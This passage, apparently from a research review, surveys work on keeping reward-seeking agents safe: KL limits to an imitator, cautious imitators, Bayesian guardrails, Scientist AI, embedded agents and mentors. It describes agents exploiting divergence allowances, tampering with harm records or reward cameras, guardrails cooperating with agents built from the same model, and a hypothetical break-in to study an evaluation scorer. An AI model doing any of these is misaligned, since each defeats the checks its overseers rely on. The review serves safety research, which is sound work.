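where the sum runs over every sequence of actions a that the agent might take. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the agent always does something that the base policy would do with probability q, its divergence is ln(1/q). A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the agent make certain of something that the base policy would do once in 22,000 attempts, and a limit of 20 nats stretches this to once in 485 million. Because the limit applies to an average, even a one-in-a-trillion act can have a probability of about 39% under a limit of 10 nats.

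If the base policy would never take some action, an agent that might take it has infinite divergence from the base policy, so any finite limit on divergence rules that action out. This would be a strong protection if the base policy were a trusted human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how it can fail when the base policy only imitates one.

Suppose a person never presses a certain red button, but an imitator of that person assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to pressing it. The imitator is excellent by the standard used in training, since KL(human‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats. But an agent that always presses the button has a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the human.

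The paper's main theorem concerns moments when some simple event E has just happened for the first time. The imitator is a Bayesian mixture over all computable models of the human. For each model ν, the mixture also contains a model ν′ that copies ν until E happens and then pursues reward. The program for ν′ is longer by at most Δ bits, which describe E, the reward function and a target level of reward, plus a fixed amount of code. ν and ν′ have made identical predictions so far, so the reward-seeking models still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and

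KL(reward-seeking policy‖imitator) ≤ Δ bits.

A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits. If Δ is 28 bits, the agent can switch to pursuing reward nearly optimally for the rest of its life, even if no human would ever behave that way.

This construction also produces the doomsday worlds in Golden Handcuffs, but it has the opposite effect there. An open-minded planner becomes cautious after a novel event because anything might follow, while an open-minded imitator becomes permissive because the human might do anything.

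More training data helps very little. The number of human actions the imitator has seen affects the bound only because more of the simple events have already happened in a longer record. Others always remain, such as reaching step one billion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can imitate the human until such an event and save its whole allowance for afterwards.

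Total variation distance could be a worse measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could put 1% of its probability on a reward-maximizing catastrophe, even if the base policy were the actual human.

The proposed remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from 2021, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it. As long as the true model of the human, μ, is among the leading models, the cautious imitator ν_α never gives an action more probability than μ does. It follows that

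KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ),

so an agent within a given distance of the cautious imitator is also within that distance of the human. In the button example, one leading model that rules out the button is enough to make pressing it infinitely costly. The price is that sometimes no policy is within the limit. The agent then has to leave the step to a human.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues could not test this remedy on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at that scale. They instead tested the failure it is meant to prevent, using as the base policy Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open language model.

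The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received the rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Each transcript ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent was a small trained layer that adjusted Mixtral's probabilities for the next token based on Mixtral's internal activations.

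The usual fixed penalty per token worked poorly because it was either outweighed by a high reward or so strong that the agent learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per transcript into the agent, which could choose how much of it to use on each token. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

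The agents with an allowance of 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long exchange of silences reliably earned reward. Starting one used most of the agents' allowance in the first few messages. Mixtral then gave further silence a higher probability, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. These agents also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. An allowance of 10 nats was too small for all this, and the agents with that allowance were silent only part of the time.

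Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the teacher with less reward training in every pairing.

| Pairing | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10 nats | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20 nats | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

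Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the transcripts without raising the allowance. Although this halved the average divergence from Mixtral per token, the agents with 10 nats were silent about as often as before, and those with 20 nats were silent more often. Developers who watch only the divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

The experiment kept the limit on total divergence but replaced the exact Bayesian mixture with a trained network. It also left out the unprecedented event, since the agents could stay silent from the first message. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test their claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. A language model's tendency to continue any pattern it is given might explain the result as well as the theorem does. The claim that the agents diverged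 more from real teachers than from Mixtral depends on the plausible guess that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives empty replies.

Still, the experiment measured a bad outcome directly, and it is good evidence that a limit that looks tight can allow unwanted behaviour. The only evidence that the cautious alternative is safe comes from the theorem.

### A guardrail made of plausible theories

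A closeness limit restricts an agent's whole policy, whereas a guardrail checks each proposed action and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bases this estimate on a set of theories about the world. It assumes that one of the theories is correct, but not that we know which one. A majority vote among the theories can be wrong, but the highest estimate of harm is never below the correct theory's estimate.

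The whole committee would be far too worried, so the guardrail consults only plausible theories. It selects them by the cautious imitator's rule: a theory's weight must be at least α times the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories,

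for every action at every time. The proof needs only that the true theory stays in the set, as the true demonstrator does in the imitator's theorem.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works. It multiplies each theory's weight by its estimate of the probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. After enough data, this theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed.

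A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. An action has a 1% risk under theory A, which has 90% of the weight. The risk is 20% under theory B, which has 9% of the weight, and 90% under theory C, which has 1%. The guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 10%.

| Rule | Theories that set the estimate | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A, B and C | 3.6% | Allow |
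| Highest product of weight and risk | B | 20% | Block |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.5 | A | 1% | Allow |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.05 | A and B | 20% | Block |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.005 | A, B and C | 90% | Block |

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory could predict actual harm, and another recorded harm. The two agree as long as the recording works, so both can stay in the plausible set. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The average is less reliable here, because once tampering succeeds, the data fit the wrong theory better.

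#### The exploding bandit

They tested these rules in a game with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. A lever's average reward is the number of its features on that list, with random noise added to each pull. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, updates its beliefs exactly, and tends to choose the levers that look most rewarding. If any reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends.

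The limit was the average reward of the best lever in a typical game. A lever with that average would explode on half of its pulls, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and each setting ran for 10,000 episodes. For comparison, one guardrail used the weighted average, and another used the true probability of harm, which a guardrail would not normally have.

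The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions with a strict threshold but many with a 10% threshold. These were not caused by errors in its estimates, since an agent that took a 10% risk on every pull would have a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 pulls.

When α was close to 1, the plausible-theory guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The simpler rule for independent data was about as conservative as a very low α, although the observations in this game are not independent.

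These results give little reason to prefer the theorem's device to simple averaging. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The agent probably earns a useful reward only at settings outside the guaranteed range.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the plausible set overestimated the risk. For larger α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But among actions with a true risk of 50%, the set usually underestimated the risk when α was large. The good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, which is the same problem that average calibration has with rare events.

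The experiment kept realizability and exact Bayesian updating, and it measured safety by counting explosions. It had no mentor, so the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every lever. The agent also had an exact definition of harm. A guardrail that works against a known danger of unknown probability may still fail against a danger that nobody described. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to find the cautious theories quickly and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

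### Scientist AI

Bengio described the larger plan in 2024 as a "cautious scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. It generates theories to explain observed data, then uses them to calculate the probability of each answer, and these calculations are its only "actions".

By 2026, the design had more specific training requirements. A language model learns from text in which true statements, lies and guesses look alike. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires every statement in the data to be labelled before training as something somebody communicated, unless it is a direct measurement or has a proof. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The statement is labelled only as the company's claim, and the Predictor has to judge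 from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

The Predictor would then serve as a guardrail for a separate agent. If the agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms before the agent acted. Its training is meant to make it indifferent to the effects of its answers, so that it has no reason to manipulate people. This addresses the danger that the guardrail might have goals of its own, which the exploding bandit leaves out.

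These descriptions do not show that anyone had trained a Predictor of this kind, or measured how safe it is, by late 2026. The design rules out starting from an ordinary pretrained language model, but *Safety from Honesty* suggests that experiments that fine-tune such a model on labelled data "could serve as evidence" that the approach is safer and reasons more accurately. Until such a comparison exists, the case for Scientist AI rests on its theory. Even a favourable result would not fully test the intended design, because the fine-tuned model might keep behaviours from pretraining that the intended design would never acquire.

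### Pessimism in a reward model

Golden Handcuffs needs a planner that expects the worst from novel situations. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, suggest that existing machine-learning techniques might provide one, and cite work that trained a form of pessimism into neural networks "in a different context". They report no experiments with their own agent or the 2020 pessimistic agent.

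They cite *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025). In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the comparisons cover only some kinds of answer, the reward model may greatly overrate others, and the language model learns to produce those. Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty.

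Xu and colleagues instead change the reward model so that it no longer overrates such answers. Their method, PET, repeatedly generates n answers, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model to reduce

(average reward of the picked answers − average reward of reference answers) + c · (error on the human comparisons).

The first part lowers the scores of the answers that currently score highest. The second part, an error term with a weight c that the designers choose, penalizes any change that contradicts people's stated preferences. Suppose the reward model gives a high score to summaries that only list keywords. If nobody compared such a list with anything, PET can lower its score with little increase in the error term. If people did compare them and preferred the lists, lowering the score would increase the error term.

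On a standard set of online posts, the best of several generated summaries, selected with the original reward model, beat the human-written ones 32.0% of the time. PET raised this to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a language model on the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty. The model moved far from the original data but generally performed as well as or better than several leading methods. On a set of film reviews, where the true reward could be checked, they also got a significantly higher reward than the baselines.

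The PET experiments are useful evidence that a neural network can learn to discount its own high scores, but they don't show that it would call for help before an unprecedented disaster. Xu and colleagues' theorem guarantees good performance compared with policies that the data cover, whereas Golden Handcuffs is meant to handle events that no data cover. PET also replaces the mixture over possible worlds with a single reward model, and omits the mentor and the long-term consequences of actions. The experiments measured the quality of short texts, so any safety benefit for an agent in the world is an inference.

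The results also don't refute the argument for staying close to a human policy. An unusual summary can be harmless, and a reader can judge it and easily discard it before anything depends on it, but an agent's unusual action may be impossible to undo.

### A test across model sizes

The cautious imitator is a good candidate for a stronger test, because its theorem leads to a clear prediction and the silent teacher is an example of the kind of failure it should prevent. An experimenter could approximate it with eight networks trained separately to imitate the same mentor. Each action would get the lowest probability that any of the eight gave it, and an agent trained for reward would have to stay within a fixed divergence of the result. If no action met this limit, the mentor would act instead. Cohen and colleagues think such a group of models may be progress, but they hesitate to endorse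 it where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models may miss the same possibility. The experimenter could measure how often this happens in a simulation.

The setting could be a simulated warehouse that the agent runs by text commands. The mentor would be a program that does the job adequately. The experimenter would add twenty hazards with invented rules, such as a sprinkler system that ruins the stock if anyone stacks three blue crates by the north door. Each hazard would lie on a shortcut that earns extra reward. The mentor would never trigger a hazard, and the training data would not mention any of them.

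The experimenter has to invent the rules because large language models were trained on accounts of familiar disasters. A model that refuses to delete the only backup of a database may be recognising a well-known mistake, in which case the refusal is not evidence that the device works. The experimenter should also include twenty harmless shortcuts that are equally unfamiliar. If the device blocks these as often as it blocks the hazards, it makes the system safer by stopping harmless actions too.

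Model size should vary separately for the agent and the imitators, for example from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, with four sizes of each. A large agent with small imitators is the most worrying combination, since the agent may find actions that all eight imitators wrongly allow. Testing only agents and imitators of equal size would miss this case. For each of the sixteen combinations, the experimenter would report the reward earned, the share of steps the mentor took, and the number of hazards the agent was the first to trigger.

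Several simple baselines would help to explain the results.

| Baseline | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No device | How strongly the hazards tempt the agent |
| Closeness to one ordinary imitator | Whether the device improves on standard practice |
| Average of the eight imitators | Whether taking the lowest probability matters |
| A detector of unfamiliar inputs that calls the mentor | Whether a cheaper device works as well |
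| Mentor calls at random times | Whether the device calls at the right moments |
| Mentor alone | Whether the agent is worth using |

The comparison is fair only if all the systems that share control with the mentor call the mentor equally often, say on 1% of steps. Otherwise a device could do better simply by calling the mentor more often. The experimenter can repeat the comparison at several call rates by adjusting each system's threshold.

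An agent can trigger a given hazard for the first time only once, so each trial needs a fresh copy with no memory of earlier trials. Distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 trials per system. Those trials measure only one set of trained networks, so judging the training method requires training several sets from different starting weights. Even if ten sets showed no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

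The most encouraging result would be few or no violations at every size, with fewer mentor calls as the imitators grow and more reward than the mentor earns. If violations rose with the size of the agent, developers would need to scale up the imitators with it. Larger imitators might also be more alike, which would make the lowest probability among them a less cautious estimate. The mentor would then get fewer calls just as the agent became better at finding the imitators' shared mistakes.

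The experimenter can detect some of this before any accident happens. In the theorem, an act that the human would never do can have a probability of exactly zero, and then no finite limit permits it. A network's usual output layer never gives exactly zero, so for every hazard there is a finite limit at which the agent can trigger it every time. That threshold is ln(1/q) nats, where q is the lowest probability that the eight imitators give to the hazardous action. If q is one in a million, the threshold is 13.8 nats. An agent with a limit of 20 nats could then trigger the hazard every time, and a limit of 10 nats would still allow it a probability of about 76%. For each model size, the experimenter should report the lowest threshold among the hazards as well as the average, because an agent looking for reward needs only one hazard within its limit.

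## Real AI agents compared with the agents in the theory

A real agent might damage the computer it runs on, because its program, its memory and the record of its rewards are all physical things that its actions can affect. An agent in a simulated warehouse can ruin the stock but can't damage its computer. The safety proofs don't account for this risk to real agents. They also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world correctly, and that a competent mentor is always available.

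### An agent inside its world

Nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can rewrite its decision rule. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its choices come from a machine that could be crushed, so critics often warn that a robot built on this model might drop an anvil on its own computer. Wyeth has replied that such an agent would notice when its motors didn't do what it had chosen, and could learn from this that the world can interfere with it. This would protect the agent only if it suffered minor damage before fatal damage.

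The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. The agent then treats an action it is considering as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a button. In one, pressing it floods the building, and agents like this one press it 10% of the time. In the other, the button is harmless, and such agents press it 90% of the time. Ordinary AIXI puts the chance that pressing causes a flood at 50%. Joint AIXI first supposes that it presses the button, which makes the harmless hypothesis nine times as likely as the flood hypothesis, so it puts the chance at 10%. In Golden Handcuffs with L = 3, the mentor takes over when the chance of a flood reaches 50%, so the mentor would take over under the ordinary estimate, but the agent could press the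 button under the joint one.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can also fail to learn a trivial environment in which the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. AIXI's mixture includes this rule with a fixed weight w, so the probability it assigns to any run of correct rewards never falls below w. For some infinite sequence of actions, however, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero.

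This failure disappears if the designer rescales the universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1 at every step. Without rescaling, they add up to less than 1 because some programs in the mixture stop printing. The rescaled mixture learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. So the unscaled mixture does learn which reward is wrong, and remains uncertain only about whether another reward will come. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but they leave this open.

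Wyeth and Hutter showed the failure only for actions chosen by an adversary. They used an adversary because AIXI's real choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, and they could find no useful guarantee about those choices. Joint AIXI might never choose the harmful sequence itself, and they conclude that nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

### When the world contains other agents

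An agent inside the world may have to predict other agents that are predicting it. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

A learner avoids this loop by weighing many strategies for its opponent, but this makes realizability hard to satisfy. Each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs and may not be on the list of strategies that the other player considers. Adding it to that list changes the other player's best strategy, which may then be missing from the first player's list. The grain-of-truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993, is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses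 to beliefs about the class.

Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects in every round, and defecting always gives the higher payoff in that round. Suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But this class works only for one known game and very simple opponents.

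*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for a class that contains every computable strategy. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An agent can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, will produce a given output with a probability above p. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is higher, "no" if it is lower, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

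Putnam's recipe fails because the oracle can answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of choosing heads is above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would be wrong. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program chooses heads exactly half the time, and the answer is consistent with the rule. An agent can still estimate any probability to any precision by querying different values of p. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth.

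The oracle also handles programs that never produce an output, by assigning their missing probability to the possible outputs. A player can then plan against a mixture of all the strategies in the class, and the resulting plan is also in the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If the game is unknown, players who use Thompson sampling get a similar guarantee, even if they don't know at first that other players exist.

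Earlier impossibility proofs do not rule this out because each relies on a condition that the new class does not meet. John Nachbar's proofs require, roughly, that some deterministic strategy in the class can always imitate a random one. The oracle's class contains a random strategy that contradicts a different deterministic one at each step, so none can imitate it forever. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's proof adds a tiny random amount to every payoff, so two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players then stop randomising and become exploitable. This proof does not apply to Wyeth and colleagues' class, which is countable and excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs.

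Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and so are the strategies that use them. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a serious advantage over exact AIXI, which may be harder to compute. But an agent that has to act now can't tell how close its current approximation is. Convergence to equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety either. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

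Vanessa Kosoy raises the more practical objection that there are many reflective oracles, and the solution requires every agent to use the same one, as if somebody had designed them all to be compatible. Human mentors and rival companies' agents don't share an oracle. Even agents that use the same approximation procedure could get different answers if they stopped it at different times.

#### Agents that predict themselves

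In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues combine the two repairs. Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. To avoid the endless regress, they build a universal predictor that remains consistent in universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

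Embedded agents take account of their resemblance to other agents. Suppose two copies of a program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In classical game theory, a rational player defects because its choice has no effect on the other's. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the other player will do. If it thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has one of 5 − 4q, so it cooperates when q is above 5/7.

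A simplicity prior encourages such beliefs. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits and saying "another copy of it" takes 20, then describing the agents takes 1,020 bits in a universe with two copies and 2,000 bits in a universe with two unrelated agents of that size. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior links agents to their surroundings in this way, and that the link's strength has no upper limit.

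Meulemans and colleagues see this as a possible route to cooperation among the many AI agents that share a base model. It could weaken the safe designs, though, if a company builds the mentor or guardrail from the same model as the agent, because both may reason that they will make the same choice and so cooperate. A guardrail that cooperates with the agent would provide almost no check on it, even less than one that only shares its errors. They do not test this scenario, and whether existing models reason this way is a separate empirical question.

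### Worlds outside every hypothesis

Even in a world without other agents, an agent's hypotheses may not include the truth. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as a pattern inside a world that can run any algorithm. Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. Any agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so the world always has more capacity than the agent. A short program might describe the whole grid exactly, but an agent inside it couldn't run that program fast enough to keep up.

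Kosoy wants guarantees that survive this. One approach that she lists measures how far the true world is from the nearest hypothesis. If that distance is d, the aim is to prove that, over T steps,

lost reward ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + d · T.

With d = 0.001, the last term allows a loss of 1,000 units over a million steps. That may be acceptable for an agent that delivers parcels. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a 0.1% chance of losing everything at the start also reduces the expected total reward by at most 1,000 units, so a slightly inefficient agent and one that takes a serious risk can both satisfy the bound.

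Her main alternative, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each one allows a whole set of environments, and the agent judges a plan by its worst result within that set. With weights w(H) on the hypotheses H, a simple version of the initial planning rule is

argmax_π Σ w(H) · min_ν V(π, ν),

where the minimum runs over the environments ν that H allows.

For example, a robot can take a parcel by lift or along a corridor. The lift works 80% of the time. Another robot controls the corridor, and its program is too large for the first robot to model. A partial hypothesis could be that the corridor is open between 30% and 100% of the time, in any pattern. The worst case is 80% for the lift and 30% for the corridor, so a robot with only this hypothesis takes the lift. Its guarantee of 80% holds whatever the other robot does. But until it has a narrower hypothesis,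 it ignores the corridor even if the corridor is open 95% of the time.

The 2020 pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but it chooses among complete models, and its proof requires one of them to be true. Partial hypotheses could make such caution more realistic. A designer could include the hypothesis that anything may happen after some event E. This would have much the same effect as including a doomsday world, but the designer wouldn't have to specify the disaster. Kosoy's programme has produced proofs for some simpler settings, but no efficient agent that works in a world as varied as ours, and traps remain a separate problem.

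### Mentors at work

The safe designs avoid traps with the help of mentors. The proofs treat a mentor's action as one step of the interaction, so the environment does not change while the mentor decides. In practice, a mentor has to be available, understand the situation and act in time.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each make a decision every two seconds and call a human mentor for 1% of their decisions. That is 50 calls a second. If each call takes a minute, 3,000 mentors must be busy at all times, which requires about 12,600 employees on 40-hour weeks. At $30 an hour, they would cost nearly $800 million a year, which few companies would pay. If the agents called for only one decision in 10,000, 30 mentors on duty would be enough. They would cost about $8 million a year, which is little compared with the value of the work that 10,000 agents could do.

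Speed is a harder problem. An agent of this kind would normally have taken 30 steps during a one-minute call, and it has to do something in the meantime, even if it only stays still. Staying still is fine for a robot holding an empty box, but it may itself cause an accident if the agent is driving a vehicle on a motorway or defending a network.

A designer can formally define the mentor as the person plus the waiting rule. The theorems still apply, but they now assume that the person and the waiting rule together never cause the bad event. The performance guarantee is also relative to this slower mentor.

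A mentor's competence depends on how she reached the situation. A good engineer may work safely on a system she designed, but make a dangerous mistake when she takes over halfway through an agent's unfamiliar redesign. A company could test for this by interrupting agents at random points in a simulation and counting how often experienced mentors cause harm after taking over. It should also interrupt the agents just before they would trigger a known hazard, since random interruptions will seldom produce the worst handovers.

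A mentor who approves thousands of harmless requests for every dangerous one will probably stop reading them closely. The company can test for this by adding invented hazards to the requests, at the same rate as real alarms, and measuring how many the mentors catch.

Real mentors also change. If the mentors' combined policy takes another 20 bits to describe after each change of staff, the prior weight of the true policy falls by a factor of about a million each time. The bound on the imitator's requests for help would grow by at least the same factor. Because the bound is so loose, this may have little effect on how the imitator behaves, but it makes the theorem even less useful for planning how many mentors to hire.

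Programs are faster and cheaper mentors than people. A simple, well-tested control program is a good choice for a narrow job, such as landing a drone. For open-ended work, the mentor would have to be almost as capable as the agent, and the company would need a reason to trust the mentor that did not already apply to the agent.

### Whether trained agents converge towards AIXI

These gaps would matter less if AIXI were a good guide to how more powerful agents will behave. AIXI Labs believes that agents trained continually by reinforcement learning, with long planning horizons, converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It says this claim needs to be more rigorous, and it is unsure what path the agents take and how close to AIXI they get. Wyeth personally relies on the more modest view that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a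 superintelligence.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, similarly call universal AI the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Hutter and Wyeth co-wrote the paper, so its view is not independent. A theoretical limit on capability also doesn't imply that real systems approach it by any particular route.

The claim is about both the abilities and the goals of better agents. They will presumably predict and plan better, and in that respect move closer to AIXI. The danger depends on the further assumption that they will aim at the reward signal itself.

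Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued for this in their 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. As with the reward button, the agent's experience fits two accounts of what it is maximising, either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera.

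Whether this experiment is worthwhile depends on how many steps the agent has left. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent assigns the camera account a 1% probability and usually earns 0.7 per step. The experiment takes one step and earns nothing if the box account is right, so the agent loses about 0.69 on average by running it. If the camera account is right and nobody interferes, the reward rises by 0.3 on every later step. With N steps left, the expected gain is 0.003 · N, which exceeds the expected loss only if N is above about 230. With 10,000 steps left, the expected gain is about 30.

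Once the agent knows that its reward depends on what the camera sees, it has reason to make sure that nobody ever removes the paper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do so and seriously harm people in the process. Their argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person and plans rationally under uncertainty. It also assumes that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the intended account, can easily test which account is right, and has enough power to overcome any resistance. The assumption about bias seems the most doubtful for language models, which learn a lot about what people mean before they receive any reward.

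#### Reward as a message

The reader who objected to AIXI Labs' announcement in July 2026 based the objection on developers' use of reward to signal what they want. Most training today starts by pretraining a model on human text, then applies reinforcement learning in separate episodes. The limited episodes make the results easier for people to judge, and the pretraining may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. The reader argued that developers will keep these features for as long as they need reward to work as a signal.

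Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also consider assistance games, in which the agent doesn't know the person's goal and has to infer it from what the person does. The reader objected that their argument combined an unlimited learner with a very crude signal. People know that they perceive everything through their senses, yet they still learn what others want. The reader asked for a series of agents that each play a harder assistance game well, until the last one suddenly ignores the signal, as AIXI would. Without such an example, we can't conclude that agents converge on the same goals just because their abilities converge.

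This is a strong objection to treating present systems as weak versions of AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues also note that AIXI uses its predictions of the future to plan, whereas developers typically use the predictive model only as a starting point for a policy, which they then adjust according to what earned reward in the past. Short episodes give such a policy little reason to plan a takeover of the reward channel. But the policy can still stumble on a way to cheat, and training will reinforce the cheating if it earns a high reward.

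The objection is weaker for future agents. Companies want agents that can work for weeks without supervision, and a week's work is hard to judge step by step. If developers respond by rewarding final results over long periods, their agents will come closer to the setting of the 2022 argument. Developers may instead find better ways to supervise the steps.

Continual training has technical obstacles too. Lewandowski and colleagues tested whether networks could keep adapting their behaviour by learning new predictions, comparing each network with a copy that had stopped learning. The usual nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew. The task was artificial, but the results are a reason to doubt that longer training will automatically produce a better approximation of an ideal learner. An agent much smaller than its world may have to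 keep replacing old knowledge with new, without settling into a fixed optimal policy.

### What observation could add

The behaviour of deployed agents could also be relevant to the claim. Suppose hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's computers. Investigators who read the agents' messages might conclude that the agents were trying more to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

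If such an incident occurred, it would be relevant to convergence because the agents would have gone far outside their task to target the process that scored them. In the 2022 argument, an agent has to learn how its reward is produced before it can take control of that reward. The incident would make it harder to dismiss that kind of behaviour as a peculiarity of ideal agents.

But an agent might study a scorer only to find out what the task requires. Training on many automatically scored tasks could also teach it to investigate scorers habitually, even when it gains nothing by doing so. An evaluation score need not be a reward, since developers can measure a model without training it on the result. An agent that cared only about its training reward would therefore have reason to study an evaluation scorer only if it believed the score affected that reward.

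Hundreds of agents would not be hundreds of independent cases if they came from one developer and communicated with one another. Their messages would also explain their cooperation more simply than the reasoning about similar agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe. Most importantly, convergence is a claim about how behaviour changes as agents become more powerful and plan further ahead, which a single incident cannot show.

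Developers could make the comparison by saving copies of a model at several stages of training. Each copy would do a job in a sealed simulation, where the experimenter knows the true quality of the work and the copy can alter a separate recorded score. The experimenter would vary how long the job is, how hard the score is to alter, and how the simulation records it. Three explanations of why a model might be interested in scoring lead to different predictions.

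| What the experimenter changes | The agent maximises reward | It has a habit of investigating scorers | It reads the score as a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training | Tampering rises | Tampering rises, mainly in settings that look like tests | Tampering stays rare |
| A longer job | Tampering starts once the gain exceeds the cost | Little effect | Little effect |
| An unfamiliar way of recording the score | Tampering continues | Tampering mostly stops | Tampering stays rare |
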